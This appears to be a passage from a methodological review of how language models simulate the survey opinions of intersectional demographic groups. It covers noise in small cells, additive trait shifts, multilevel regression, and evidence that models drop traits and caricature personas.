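To see how far chance alone could separate two distributions, the researchers split each group of at least 40 people into random halves and compared them. The average TV between halves was 0.079 for groups with one trait, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three. Both halves came from the same group, so these gaps are pure sampling noise. They overstate the noise in a comparison with the full group, because each half has only half the respondents and both halves are noisy. Even a perfect prediction, compared with the full sample of n respondents, would have an expected distance of about:

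E[TV] ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the true share of people who choose answer i. This is half the expected gap between two halves, so the averages above correspond to about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07. For thirty people and four equally popular answers, it gives 0.13, so a designer who found a TV of 0.13 between a cell of thirty and a model's prediction would have no evidence that the model was wrong.

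An ensemble that stops at single traits loses real differences between groups. After correcting for noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos still found that groups became more distinctive as traits were combined. The groups' squared distance from the population rose from 0.0082 with one trait to 0.0147 with two and 0.0204 with three, a 2.5-fold increase (about 1.6-fold in ordinary distance). The growth appeared in every set of three traits they checked, so it does not depend on one unusual combination.

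### Adding one shift to another

Combined groups are more distinctive, but they are also fairly predictable. If A and B are two traits, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the distribution for people with both is close to the population's distribution plus the two separate shifts:

p_AB ≈ p_pop + (p_A − p_pop) + (p_B − p_pop) = p_A + p_B − p_pop

Each of 236,752 comparisons covered one question and a pair of traits shared by at least 100 respondents. It tested whether the sum of the two traits' separate shifts or the better of the two single shifts was closer in direction to the actual shift among people with both traits. The sum was closer in 44.4% of comparisons, but the test favours single shifts because it picks the better of the two after the fact and noise decides many close comparisons. In a simulated population with the same cell sizes, where shifts added perfectly, the sum was closer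 in only 49.3%.

The researchers also estimated how much of each single-trait shift appears in the combined group. The median was 0.95 for both traits, where 1 would mean perfect addition. When they predicted pairs from the real single-trait distributions, the average TV error was 0.062. This understates the error, because the same people were in the pair and in the two larger groups. When they used half of the respondents to make the prediction and the other half to test it, the error rose to 0.106. But noise in the test half would give even a perfect prediction an error of about 0.095, so adding the shifts still predicted the pairs well.

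Support for legal abortion is 71% among Black adults, 36% among Republicans and 60% overall, so the rule's first guess for Black Republicans is 71 + 36 − 60 = 47%. The published percentages alone are not enough to confirm this figure, as Robinson's census example showed. The rule may also count the effect of party twice, because Black Americans are more likely than others to be Democrats, which may explain some of the 11-point gap between Black adults and adults overall. If race made no difference within each party, support among Black Republicans would be 36%, and the estimate would be 11 points too high. A median over all pairs of traits can hide such cases.

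Addition also works best when the shifts are small, as they were on most of these questions. If 60% of a population supports a policy and two traits each lower support by 35 points, the rule predicts −10% support. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had to replace negative shares with zero in 15.1% of the pairs they used to calibrate their test. Shifts tend to be larger on value-laden topics such as abortion than on the average survey question.

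The evidence comes from one country, one language and one panel, and stops in 2021. Many people answered several waves, so the waves are not independent samples of Americans. The direct test of addition used only pairs with at least 100 respondents, which leaves out the rarest combinations. Because every question had fixed answers, the results do not show whether people with two traits have experiences or arguments that neither larger group shares. Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe such distinct experiences, particularly of discrimination, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos say explicitly that their result doesn't contradict her account.

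### Partial pooling

So far, the choice has been between a cell's own data and a figure from larger groups. Partial pooling uses both:

estimate = λȳ + (1 − λ)m, where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here ȳ is the share in the cell's own sample, m is the prediction from larger groups, and τ² is the variance of true cell values around such predictions. The weight λ exceeds one half exactly when τ² > σ²/n. This is the earlier inequality, with the typical squared difference replacing the unknown one for a single cell.

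Suppose that 18 of 30 Black Republicans in a survey, or 60%, support legal abortion, and that the prediction is 47%. If cells typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, τ² is 0.0025. With σ² at 0.25, σ²/n is 0.0083, so λ is 0.23 and the estimate is 0.23 × 60 + 0.77 × 47, or about 50%. Its typical error is 4.4 points, compared with 9.1 for the sample alone and 5 for the prediction alone. With 300 respondents and the same sample result, λ would be 0.75 and the estimate 57%, while with no respondents the estimate would equal the prediction.

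The estimate depends heavily on τ². If cells typically differed from their predictions by 10 points, λ would be 0.55 with the same thirty respondents, and the estimate would rise to 54%. Statisticians estimate τ² from the variation across all the cells, so the method needs many cells but not many people in each.

Pooling can also hide a cell's real differences. If true support among Black Republicans were 70%, the estimate from thirty respondents would average only 52%. Pooling reduces overall error across cells but increases it for the small groups least like the others. Those may be the groups a designer added to the ensemble because their views differed. Reporting the cell's size and the prediction next to the estimate at least lets readers see this effect.

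### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Pollsters usually apply partial pooling through multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) credits the method to Gelman and Little in 1997 and describes it in two steps. In the first, a regression predicts the answer in every cell from its traits. For a yes-or-no question, a simple version is:

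log(θⱼ / (1 − θⱼ)) = α + a_age + a_race + a_party + …

The left side is the log-odds of support in cell j, so every prediction stays between 0% and 100%. The model treats the coefficients for each trait as draws from a common distribution, which pulls the coefficient of a small group, such as a minority religion, towards the average unless the data are strong. It estimates the coefficients together, so the one for race describes a difference between people of the same party and age. This avoids the double counting in the simple sum for Black Republicans.

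The second step, post-stratification, combines the cells using their sizes in the population, Nⱼ:

θ_group = Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

These steps correspond to the two parts of an ensemble's formula, d = Σ wᵢdᵢ. The regression estimates each community's opinions, dᵢ, and the population counts supply the weights, wᵢ.

Near-additivity favours MRP because a model of separate trait effects needs few coefficients. The seven traits have 31 values in total, so about 31 coefficients produce predictions for all 21,600 cells, including the empty ones. If opinions in combined groups were unrelated to those in the larger groups, these predictions would be useless. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore treat their result as evidence for MRP, and argue that simulated respondents should be tested against it. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) explains that researchers often expect single traits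 and simple combinations to predict more than complex ones, and that multilevel models build in this expectation by shrinking the complex terms.

Researchers still disagree about how many interactions, or combinations of traits, to include. At one extreme, estimating each cell separately involves no pooling, as *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) points out. At the other, a model with no interactions assumes that age has the same effect in every race and party. Ghitza and Gelman (2013), in *Deep Interactions with MRP*, added many interactions to estimate turnout and vote choice in small groups for the 2004 and 2008 US presidential elections. *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference* (2020) reanalysed their results and found that a model of intermediate complexity performed best on held-out data.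 But leaving out interactions can make MRP look worse than it is. Goplerud (2024), in *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, found that many comparisons with machine learning had left them out, and that hierarchical models with interactions nearly matched or outperformed the newer methods.

The data are even thinner if an ensemble has to reproduce how answers to several questions go together. *Multivariate MRP* (2025) notes that even large surveys have too few respondents to directly estimate joint answers to two or three questions by state. A designer who wants a community member with a coherent set of views, and not just the right percentage on each question, therefore needs a statistical model even for fairly broad groups.

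### Cases where combinations mattered

Studies of how people judge the safety of AI outputs give examples of interactions between demographic traits that a model with separate effects for each trait would miss. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed the DICES ratings, in which 252 people from the United States and India judged 1,340 chatbot conversations, with between 60 and 104 people rating each one. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Seventy percent of the Black raters considered the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. Each group had only about two dozen raters, so the 34-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points.

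Homan and colleagues fitted multilevel models that accounted for differences in how strict raters were and how bad conversations were. One version had separate effects for race, gender, age and education, and another let the effects of gender, age and education vary by race. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but their combination did. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women's odds of reporting one were about half those of white men. A model with only separate effects would average these opposite patterns into a small overall effect for women.

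Yet the interactions hardly improved prediction. The demographic and other fixed effects explained 29.7% of the variance with interactions, up from 28.1% without them, and Homan and colleagues describe the predictive power of the two models as roughly the same. The total share explained, including differences between individual raters and conversations, stayed at 60.4%. A designer who looks only at overall fit could therefore miss interactions that can be important for a few groups.

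Some of the estimates are also very uncertain. Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable white raters to find a conversation unsafe, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71. Only ten raters were Indigenous, and the researchers had to combine very different peoples into one category. The result for South Asian women could partly reflect differences between countries, because many South Asian raters were probably in India, the white raters were mostly in the United States, and the models had no term for country. This omission is common. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reviewed datasets of safety ratings and found only one paper that used a robust method such as multilevel regression to study the effect of culture on disagreement, and none that accounted for all the standard demographic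 traits.

Recruiting by cell addresses thin data more directly. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) crossed two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 cells. These raters judged how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were. The team divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

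| Raters | All | Black | White | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Millennials | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Generation X | 0.97 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Black Generation Z raters were much more cohesive than either Generation Z (1.04) or Black raters as a whole (1.12), so neither larger group could represent them. But no combination of gender and age was significantly cohesive. Of the 31 two-trait groups, only Black Generation Z raters and Black millennials remained significantly cohesive after correction for multiple tests. Splitting Black raters by generation looks worthwhile here, but splitting each generation by gender does not.

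Even in this study, each image received only about one rating per cell, since each person rated about 50 images. That is enough to detect patterns across many images but not to estimate a cell's response distribution for a particular one. The approach also does not scale to all the cells that an ensemble could define. Recruiting 30 respondents for each of 21,600 cells would require 648,000 people, and members of the rarest combinations would be hard to find.

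### Scarce answers and scarce text

A cell can lack survey answers, training text or both, and the remedies differ. Partial pooling can use the answers of other young people, Hispanic people and Democrats to estimate how many young Hispanic Democrats support a policy. It cannot supply their arguments or vocabulary, which a community model has to learn from text, and few forums or newspapers are written by and for one demographic cell. People also rarely state their age, race, religion and income when they post, so a developer may not be able to find a cell's writing even when there is plenty of it.

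The reverse can happen too, as with r/Childfree, where text is plentiful but reliable percentages are missing.

Language models have an additional gap in their training data. According to Rennard and Xypolopoulos, OpinionQA publishes response distributions for groups with one trait, but no public body of text contains them for intersectional groups. A model could therefore have memorised how Republicans answered a question and how Black adults answered it, even if the figure for Black Republicans never appeared in its training data. Simulating a thousand Black Republicans measures the model's own output more precisely, but the evidence about real Black Republicans still comes from the thirty people in the survey.

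Whether a shortage of text or of survey answers matters more depends on the aim. For an Overton response, a few hundred well-chosen texts or interviews could be more useful than a precise percentage. A steered response requires text to represent the requested perspective and survey answers to check its accuracy.

### Checks before dividing further

Wu and Bodhwani think a finer division is justified only if the data support both the differences and their precision. They recommend reporting the number of respondents in each cell and comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions. For example, one can estimate the opinions of all Republicans and of Black Republicans from half of a survey, then check which estimate is closer to the opinions of Black Republicans in the other half. If the finer estimate does no better across many questions, it is mostly adding noise.

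They also recommend testing combinations of traits that the system has not seen, since a system can be accurate for age and gender separately but not for young women. Developers who use partial pooling should state their assumptions. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) derives a condition that researchers can test against their data to see whether their pooling is plausible.

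Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which the groups agree, to check whether a system invents differences. They advise repeating an analysis with other reasonable weights or groupings, particularly when the differences between systems are smaller than the uncertainty in the human data. These checks are still needed when a dataset records many traits for each respondent, because it can have columns for age, race and religion and still contain almost nobody in most combinations.

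Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) built *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark of how well language models predict groups' answers. Its test of specific groups uses one trait at a time. They wanted to include combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, but selecting on several traits would have made the groups smaller and their response distributions noisier. They concluded that a reliable test would require datasets with more participants than they had. Even for single traits, only five of their 20 datasets were large enough, including Afrobarometer, the European Social Survey and OpinionQA.

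Hu and colleagues also chose questions on which demographic groups differed significantly. This helps the benchmark test whether a model captures real differences, but it excludes many of the questions that could reveal whether a model produces false ones.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos accepted cells as small as 20 and corrected for the noise instead. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes. Averaging over hundreds of thousands of comparisons can show how traits usually combine, even if each cell is noisy. An ensemble designer estimating what Black Republicans think about one question cannot average out the noise this way, and needs more respondents, a pooled estimate or a broader community.

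## What models do with combined identities

Describing a Black Republican woman over 65 in a prompt takes hardly more effort than describing a Republican, but this can make up for thin survey data only if the model's answers reflect every trait in the prompt. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this with eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For each survey question, they had a model divide 1,000 hypothetical people with one, two or three given traits among the possible answers, then compared the result with the answers of real people with the same traits.

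### Errors as tracers

If a model puts support for a policy among Black Republicans at 50%, the figure alone doesn't reveal whether the model used both labels or only one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked for the evidence in the model's errors. The error for trait A is:

e_A = p̂_A − p_A

For people with trait A, let p̂_A be the simulated response distribution, p_A the real one, and e_A = p̂_A − p_A the model's error. Each label distorts a model's answers in a characteristic way, so we can use the error to detect whether the model used that label. In real survey data, the response shifts associated with two traits nearly add up. A model that used both labels should therefore make both errors, and its error for the pair, e_AB, should resemble e_A + e_B. If the model used only one label, e_AB should resemble e_A or e_B alone.

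The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In a hypothetical question with three options, the label "Black" makes a model overstate the first option by 10 points and understate the second by 10, while the label "Republican" makes it overstate the second by 10 and understate the third by 10. These errors sum to +10, 0 and −10. If the model's actual errors for Black Republicans are +9, −7 and −2, their similarity is 0.98 to the errors for "Black" and 0.67 to the sum, so the model has probably made little use of "Republican".

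For every pair of traits and every question, the researchers compared the sum with whichever single error was closer. The single error was closer than the sum in 78.4% of these comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and in 75.3% to 81.2% for the other seven models. The rates for the two newest models were similar, at 79.1% for GPT-5.5 and 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 5, but the researchers tested these two on only two of the 15 survey waves, one about crime and personal worries and the other about science.

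### Calibrating the contest

These percentages can't be compared with 50%, because the contest favours single traits, as it did with real respondents. Simulated answers also vary from run to run. Repeating the same prompts with GPT-4o-mini changed about 12% of them.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore built synthetic cells for which they knew the right verdict. They took GPT-4o-mini's real single-trait errors and either added them or kept only the larger one, then added noise taken from the repeated runs. The single error won 40.3% of contests when the sum was the truth, and 84.3% when one error was the truth. The observed rate lies most of the way to the second figure:

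(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

On this scale, 0 means that a model fully combines two traits, and 1 means that it uses only one. All eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95, with noise measured separately for each.

A possible objection is that all of a model's errors share a component, because the model is already wrong about the average American. Even the error for an unrelated third trait had a median similarity of 0.84 to the error for the pair, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single trait. Adding two errors also counts the shared component twice, so the researchers subtracted it once and recalibrated the contest. The models still scored between 0.80 and 0.95.

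Another version of the contest compares shifts instead of errors, where a shift is the change in a model's answers when the prompt names a group instead of the average American. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum of two shifts won 9.3% of contests, whereas perfect addition with the same noise would have won 29.7%. For real respondents, the sum won about 90% as often as perfect addition would have with the noise in their data. This version is probably the most convincing, because subtracting the model's answers for the average American removes the shared error.

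When a persona combined three traits, the sum of the errors for all three was the best match in only 7.8% to 10.0% of cells across the seven models tested. In synthetic cells, that sum would have been the best match 67.2% of the time for a model that added all three errors, and 6.6% of the time for a model that used a single trait. The error for two of the three traits was the best match in 52% to 66% of cells, and the error for one trait in about a third. A model given a persona's race, age and religion will therefore usually answer as if the prompt had left out at least one of them.

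Changing the prompt did not help. The single-trait error still won 75% to 83% of contests when models role-played one person at a time, or when the researchers read the answer probabilities directly. Telling GPT-4o-mini to integrate both identities left its rate at about 79%. The same instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 79.7% to 83.1%, and asking it to reason step by step raised the rate to 85.5%. The order of the traits mattered little. When the researchers reversed it, the same trait prevailed in 76% of cells for one model and 88% for another.

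### Which trait survives

Using one trait would do less harm if it were always the one with the larger effect on people's opinions. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the trait that prevailed in each simulation with the trait that moved real opinion further from the national average. The two matched in 53% to 58% of cells, against 50% to 52% expected by chance.

The models underused race and religion most. Across five models, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points less often than its real influence warranted, and religion 5 points less often, while gender prevailed 12.5 points more often. The models underused race even in the survey wave about racial issues. The deficit for race was smaller in GPT-5.5 than in older models on the same questions (6.2 points against 7.3), but slightly larger in Claude Sonnet 5 (8.0).

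The deficits were largest for minorities. In GPT-4o-mini, they ranged from 19 to 23 points for Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish respondents, while the label "White" prevailed 16 points too often. Much of this pattern would appear even if a model chose between two traits at random. White Americans are a majority, so their views are close to the national average and being White is rarely their more distinctive trait. Belonging to a small minority often is the more distinctive trait, and small samples exaggerate how far the minority's views are from the average. A random choice would therefore favour "White" too often and "Jewish" too rarely.

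However, random choice can't fully explain which identity prevails. When the researchers compared only the model's own shifts, without any human data, age prevailed in 63% of its pairings, race in 39% and religion in 35%. An ensemble that crosses religion with age to represent devout young people may therefore produce personas that reflect youth more than religion.

Llama-3.1-8B already had a race deficit of 10.8 points before it was trained to follow instructions, and that training changed the deficit by less than a point. Developers therefore can't avoid the problem by using a model without this training. The deficit probably comes from the text on which the model first trained.

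### Most of the inaccuracy lies in the single traits

Combining traits correctly would barely improve the simulations, because the simulated effects of the individual traits are themselves wrong. GPT-4o-mini's average total variation distance from real groups was 0.212 with one trait, 0.238 with two and 0.269 with three. Much of the increase comes from sampling noise in the smaller human groups, so it is unclear whether the extra traits helped or hurt. Rennard and Xypolopoulos then combined the traits by adding their individual shifts instead.

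| Prediction for a cell with two traits | Average TV distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, given both traits | 0.238 |
| GPT-4o-mini's own single-trait predictions, added | 0.247 |
| Real single-trait distributions, added | 0.062 |

Adding the model's own predictions worked slightly worse than prompting it with both traits. Adding the real distributions cut the distance by about three-quarters, or by more than half when the prediction and the test used different respondents.

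Some of the single-trait error has little to do with identity. GPT-4o-mini assigned "refused" to 5.1% of its simulated respondents, compared with 0.7% of real respondents. Leaving out refusals lowered its single-trait distance from 0.212 to 0.168. The prompts also named no year, so a model might describe opinions from a later period than the surveys. More of the error comes from exaggerating some traits and understating others.

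Better models reduce these errors but don't combine traits any better. GPT-5.5's distance from real groups was 34% to 38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, but it favoured single traits just as often. A designer who needs the views of Black Republicans and has survey figures for Black adults, Republicans and the whole country would probably get a better estimate by starting with the national figure and adding each group's difference from it than by prompting a model for the combination.

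Unusual combinations were no harder to simulate than common ones. Republican atheists had one of the largest total variation distances, 0.277, but about 0.099 of that was noise from the small human sample, and the rest was below the average for a typical combination. Designers therefore have no reason to trust common personas more than rare ones.

### When extra traits lower agreement

The survey experiment combined at most three traits. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of traits in datasets with five to nine traits each. The toxicity dataset has eight, which make 255 combinations. Five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters predicted how a person would rate a text's toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, or which emotion the person would attach to a described event.

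For the four rating tasks, the researchers measured agreement between the model and individual annotators with weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. For emotions, they used accuracy. The table shows how many traits the best prompt contained, where 0 means the prompt described no person.

| Task (traits available) | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
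| Toxicity (8) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sentiment (9) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Politeness (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offensiveness (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Emotion (7) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks at one to three traits. That was true in 11 of the 25 cases, but in 12 the best prompt had no traits, and in the other two it had four or five. One of the 11 is doubtful because the paper gives two different scores for Mistral's prompt without traits on offensiveness, 0.243 and 0.284, and the three-trait prompt scored 0.246.

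Picking the best of many combinations also makes traits look more useful than they are, since one of 255 prompts may score best by luck. The prompt with all the traits is a fairer test, because each task has only one. It did worse than the prompt with no traits in 19 of the 25 cases.

Naming a single trait could greatly raise or lower a model's performance. On emotions, naming the person's age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61%, while naming the country lowered Gemma's from 73% to 47%. On politeness, naming the annotator's race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252 but raised Gemma's from 0.372 to 0.407. A trait that helps one model therefore has to be tested again on other models.

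It is hard to predict which traits will help. A trait's influence on human ratings did not correlate significantly with its usefulness in a prompt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that a trait helps when its groups react to the same words similarly and fails when they react in opposite ways. This fits race and LGBTQ status, which helped most of the models with toxicity. But a prompt names only one group at a time, so it isn't obvious why opposite reactions among men and women should prevent a model from imitating a woman. The theory also doesn't fit the emotion task. Reactions were more consistent across countries and fields of study than across ages, yet age was the most useful trait for Qwen and Mistral.

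These results concern individual judgements of short texts. Demographic traits predict such judgements poorly even for a trained model, as Orlikowski and colleagues found for toxicity. An ensemble that matches a response distribution has an easier task, because errors about individuals can cancel. Still, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also tests the assumption that more detail improves a persona. It reports that the numerical representations of personas progressively collapsed as their profiles grew from two traits to richer descriptions.

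### Choosing traits to suit the question

The relevance of a persona's attributes may matter more than their number. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) gave every persona five attributes but varied the method of choosing them. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany, with up to 582 variables, so a persona could include a person's habits and attitudes as well as age or income. Six models then predicted individual respondents' answers to 20 questions from each survey, and the researchers compared the combined predictions with the real response distributions.

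Personas improved the match on average, whichever selection method the researchers used. They worked better on questions that divided people than on questions with near-consensus, while prompts without a persona worked better on the near-consensus questions. This is probably because a model's default answer tends to be the majority view. When almost everyone agrees, that answer is nearly enough, and extra details can only pull the model away from it. The result is encouraging for pluralistic ensembles, which mainly answer contested questions.

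Choosing attributes from survey data, either the five variables most correlated with the answers or the five that a statistical model found most predictive, worked better than asking a language model to choose. The language models' choices were also unstable. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the most consistent model, chose its most frequent attribute in only 58% of runs, averaged over the questions.

Calculating these correlations requires people's answers to a question, but those answers are what the system is supposed to predict. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using data from the same or a similar question. For example, a designer could use an old survey on abortion to choose traits for a new question about it. If no survey has covered the subject, the language model's less reliable choice of traits may be the only option.

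### How Demographic Pluralism builds its groups

Wu and colleagues' system, Demographic Pluralism, always uses age and sex. For each question and country, a language model, Mistral-7B, decides whether to add education, religion or ethnicity. The system then removes empty and implausible combinations, which leaves about a third of the original ones. Some of the categories are broad. For example, there are only two age bands, 15 to 64 and 65 or over.

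Mistral next generates one typical person for each group and one to three short opinions that person might hold. In an example about Germany's influence in the European Union, a university-educated Christian man in Belgium gets two opinions, that Germany has too much influence and that it has about the right amount. His non-religious counterpart gets three, one for each possible answer. For each opinion, the main model uses the opinion and the description of the person to assign probabilities to the survey answers. The system averages these distributions within each group, then across groups.

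An average question in one country requires about 88 opinions. Using only the five opinions with the largest population weights beat Modular Pluralism by 8% to 21% in most tests. Accuracy generally levelled off at 20 to 30 opinions, so most of the smaller cells contributed little to the national estimate.

Wu and colleagues tested the full system with four main models on GlobalOpinionQA and on *VITAL*'s health and environment questions. With equal weights for the groups, the weighting that did best overall, the system reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) by 8.4% to 26.4% compared with Modular Pluralism. In a separate comparison on 1,191 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions, the reduction was 4% to 14%. Modular Pluralism scored better on this subset than on the full set, while the other methods' scores hardly changed.

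### Finer groups or more views within each

The system has finer groups than Modular Pluralism and, unlike it, gives most groups several opinions. Wu and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed. The table averages their published scores over the four main models, using equal group weights where a version has them.

| Version | JSD, GlobalOpinionQA | JSD, *VITAL* |
|---|---|---|
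| Country name only | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| Several opinions, no demographic groups | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| Demographic groups, one opinion each | 0.357 | 0.314 |
| All five traits for every question | 0.284 | 0.362 |
| Full system | 0.274 | 0.275 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, finer groups with one opinion each did worse than the six broad communities of Modular Pluralism. Using several opinions without groups produced nearly half of the full system's improvement over Modular Pluralism on both sets of questions. Adding demographic groups to a system that already had several opinions lowered the distance from 0.308 to 0.274. For a designer with a limited budget, though, writing more opinions for a few groups looks like a better first step than defining more groups.

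Mistral-7B was an exception on *VITAL*. With it as the main model, one opinion per group gave a distance of 0.275, compared with 0.328 for the full system. Results worsened when the researchers used the larger Qwen3-32B instead of Mistral to write the personas and opinions. The distance rose from 0.268 to 0.279 on GlobalOpinionQA and from 0.255 to 0.310 on *VITAL*.

Part of the benefit may come simply from spreading the predictions over more answers. If the system writes one opinion for each option, as it did for the non-religious Belgian, the average will be fairly even whatever Belgians think. Real opinion was also spread out in 57% of the GlobalOpinionQA cases, where no answer had more than 60% support, and the system's gains were largest in those cases. But on questions with a clear majority, its predictions stayed about as concentrated as those of other methods, so it did more than add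 uncertainty everywhere.

Wu and colleagues also compared 79% of the simulated groups with real ones, using individual records from Pew and the World Values Survey. With Qwen2.5-7B as the main model, the average distance between a simulated group and the real one fell from 0.381 with one opinion per group to 0.267 with several. The country-level distance fell from 0.314 to 0.211. The country-level improvement therefore did not come only from errors cancelling across groups.

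This check does not show that the system captured the differences between groups. If it had predicted the same moderately spread distribution for everyone in Belgium, its distance from each Belgian group's answers might also have fallen. A stricter test would check whether each group's real answers are closer to the prediction for that group or to the prediction for the whole country.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* takes a similar approach to variety. It pools answers from 30 different personas for each group, and each persona gives a probability for every possible answer instead of picking one.

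### When more traits helped

The choice of traits mattered far more for health and the environment than for general questions. Using all five traits every time raised the average distance by 0.087 on *VITAL* and by 0.010 on GlobalOpinionQA. The selected traits also varied more from country to country on *VITAL*.

A second test by Wu and colleagues seems to contradict this. They took the cases for which every set of traits was available and applied the same set to every case, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main model. The table shows how much each addition lowered the distance compared with age and sex alone.

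| Traits added to age and sex | Gain on GlobalOpinionQA | Gain on *VITAL* |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.010 | 0.121 |
| Religion and ethnicity | 0.023 | 0.199 |
| Education, religion and ethnicity | 0.024 | 0.200 |

Using all five traits together worked best in this test, although education added almost nothing to the other four. The researchers warn against comparing effect sizes between the two tests, because they cover different cases. The results may conflict because the education figures come from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The second test may therefore have left out many of the places where a fixed set of five traits works badly.

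Religion and ethnicity were the most useful additions in a system made of prompted personas, even though models tend to underuse religion and race when a prompt combines traits. Both findings can be true because Demographic Pluralism averages over dozens of personas, so a label that changes the answers of only some personas can still improve the average. The opinions it generates for each persona may also give the main model information it would not infer from the label. A better national distribution is therefore weak evidence that any one persona represents its whole combination of traits.

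### Prompted personas and trained community models

The evidence that models drop traits comes from prompts that list demographic labels. Rennard and Xypolopoulos limit their conclusion to such prompts and say that life stories or interviews might work differently. Fröhling and colleagues cite research by Park and others, who found that personas based on interviews or on answers to many survey questions predicted responses much better than personas with only age, gender, race and political ideology.

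A community model may avoid this problem. If developers could find enough text by Black Republicans, which would be difficult, a model trained on it would learn from people who have both traits and would not have to combine two labels. But the main model in a modular ensemble still works from a prompt. If a user asks Modular Pluralism for a Black Republican's view, the main model has to choose among comments from six political communities, and could easily choose by party alone.

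Modular Pluralism's six community models learned mainly from American news and social media, while the test covered 131 countries and Demographic Pluralism's prompted personas had details about each one. Demographic Pluralism's advantage therefore does not show that prompting generally works better than training. Training on actual survey answers gave mixed results in the same comparison. A method by Cao and colleagues that fine-tunes the main model on response distributions had a distance of 0.217 with Mistral-7B, well below Demographic Pluralism's 0.292, but did worse than Demographic Pluralism with the other three models.

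Training may be most useful for correcting how models simulate single traits. Suh and colleagues brought simulated groups much closer to real ones by training models on the real groups' full response distributions. A designer could train a model this way for Black adults and for Republicans separately, then add the two shifts to estimate the views of Black Republicans. The model would not have to combine the labels itself, but the estimate would still need checking against real Black Republicans' answers, especially on questions where race and party might interact.

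## When a group label produces caricature or flattening

Most of the error in a combined persona comes from how a model handles each label separately. A label can make the gap between a simulated group and other groups too wide or too narrow. It can also make the group's members too similar or too varied. Researchers have used "flattening" to mean both that the gap is too narrow and that the members are too similar, so some of their results look more contradictory than they are.

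### Caricature in open-ended answers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), an early attempt to measure the problem in free text, defines a caricature as a simulation that is distinguishable from the model's default output and exaggerates the features that distinguish the person or group it portrays. For example, a simulated comment by a nonbinary person about computers is a caricature if it differs recognisably from the model's ordinary comment on computers and dwells on gender identity instead of computers.

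The test compares three sets of 100 texts from the same model: comments by the persona on the topic, comments by "a person" on the topic, and comments by the persona with no topic. A classifier first tries to tell the first set from the second. If it does no better than chance, there is no caricature. The researchers then find the words that separate the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts and use them to draw an axis from topic to persona, in a numerical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each set gets a score, s, for its similarity to the axis, and exaggeration is:

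E = (s_both − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Exaggeration is 0 when the persona's comments resemble anyone's comments on the topic, and 1 when they resemble what the model writes for the persona without a topic. If the score is 0.1 for comments written with both the persona and the topic, −0.2 with only the topic and 0.3 with only the persona, exaggeration is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6.

Cheng and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4 with 15 personas, using forum posts on 30 subjects and interview answers to 30 contentious Pew questions. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. General, uncontroversial topics such as health and relationships produced more exaggeration than specific ones, probably because a vague prompt leaves the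 model little to write about except the label.

These findings describe one model from 2023. A high score means that the model drifts from the subject towards the persona's identity, but real members of the group might do so too, and the test uses no human writing to check this. The test can also miss stereotypes. One comment by a simulated woman praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet the "woman" persona had low exaggeration scores.

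### Outsiders' impressions and missing variety

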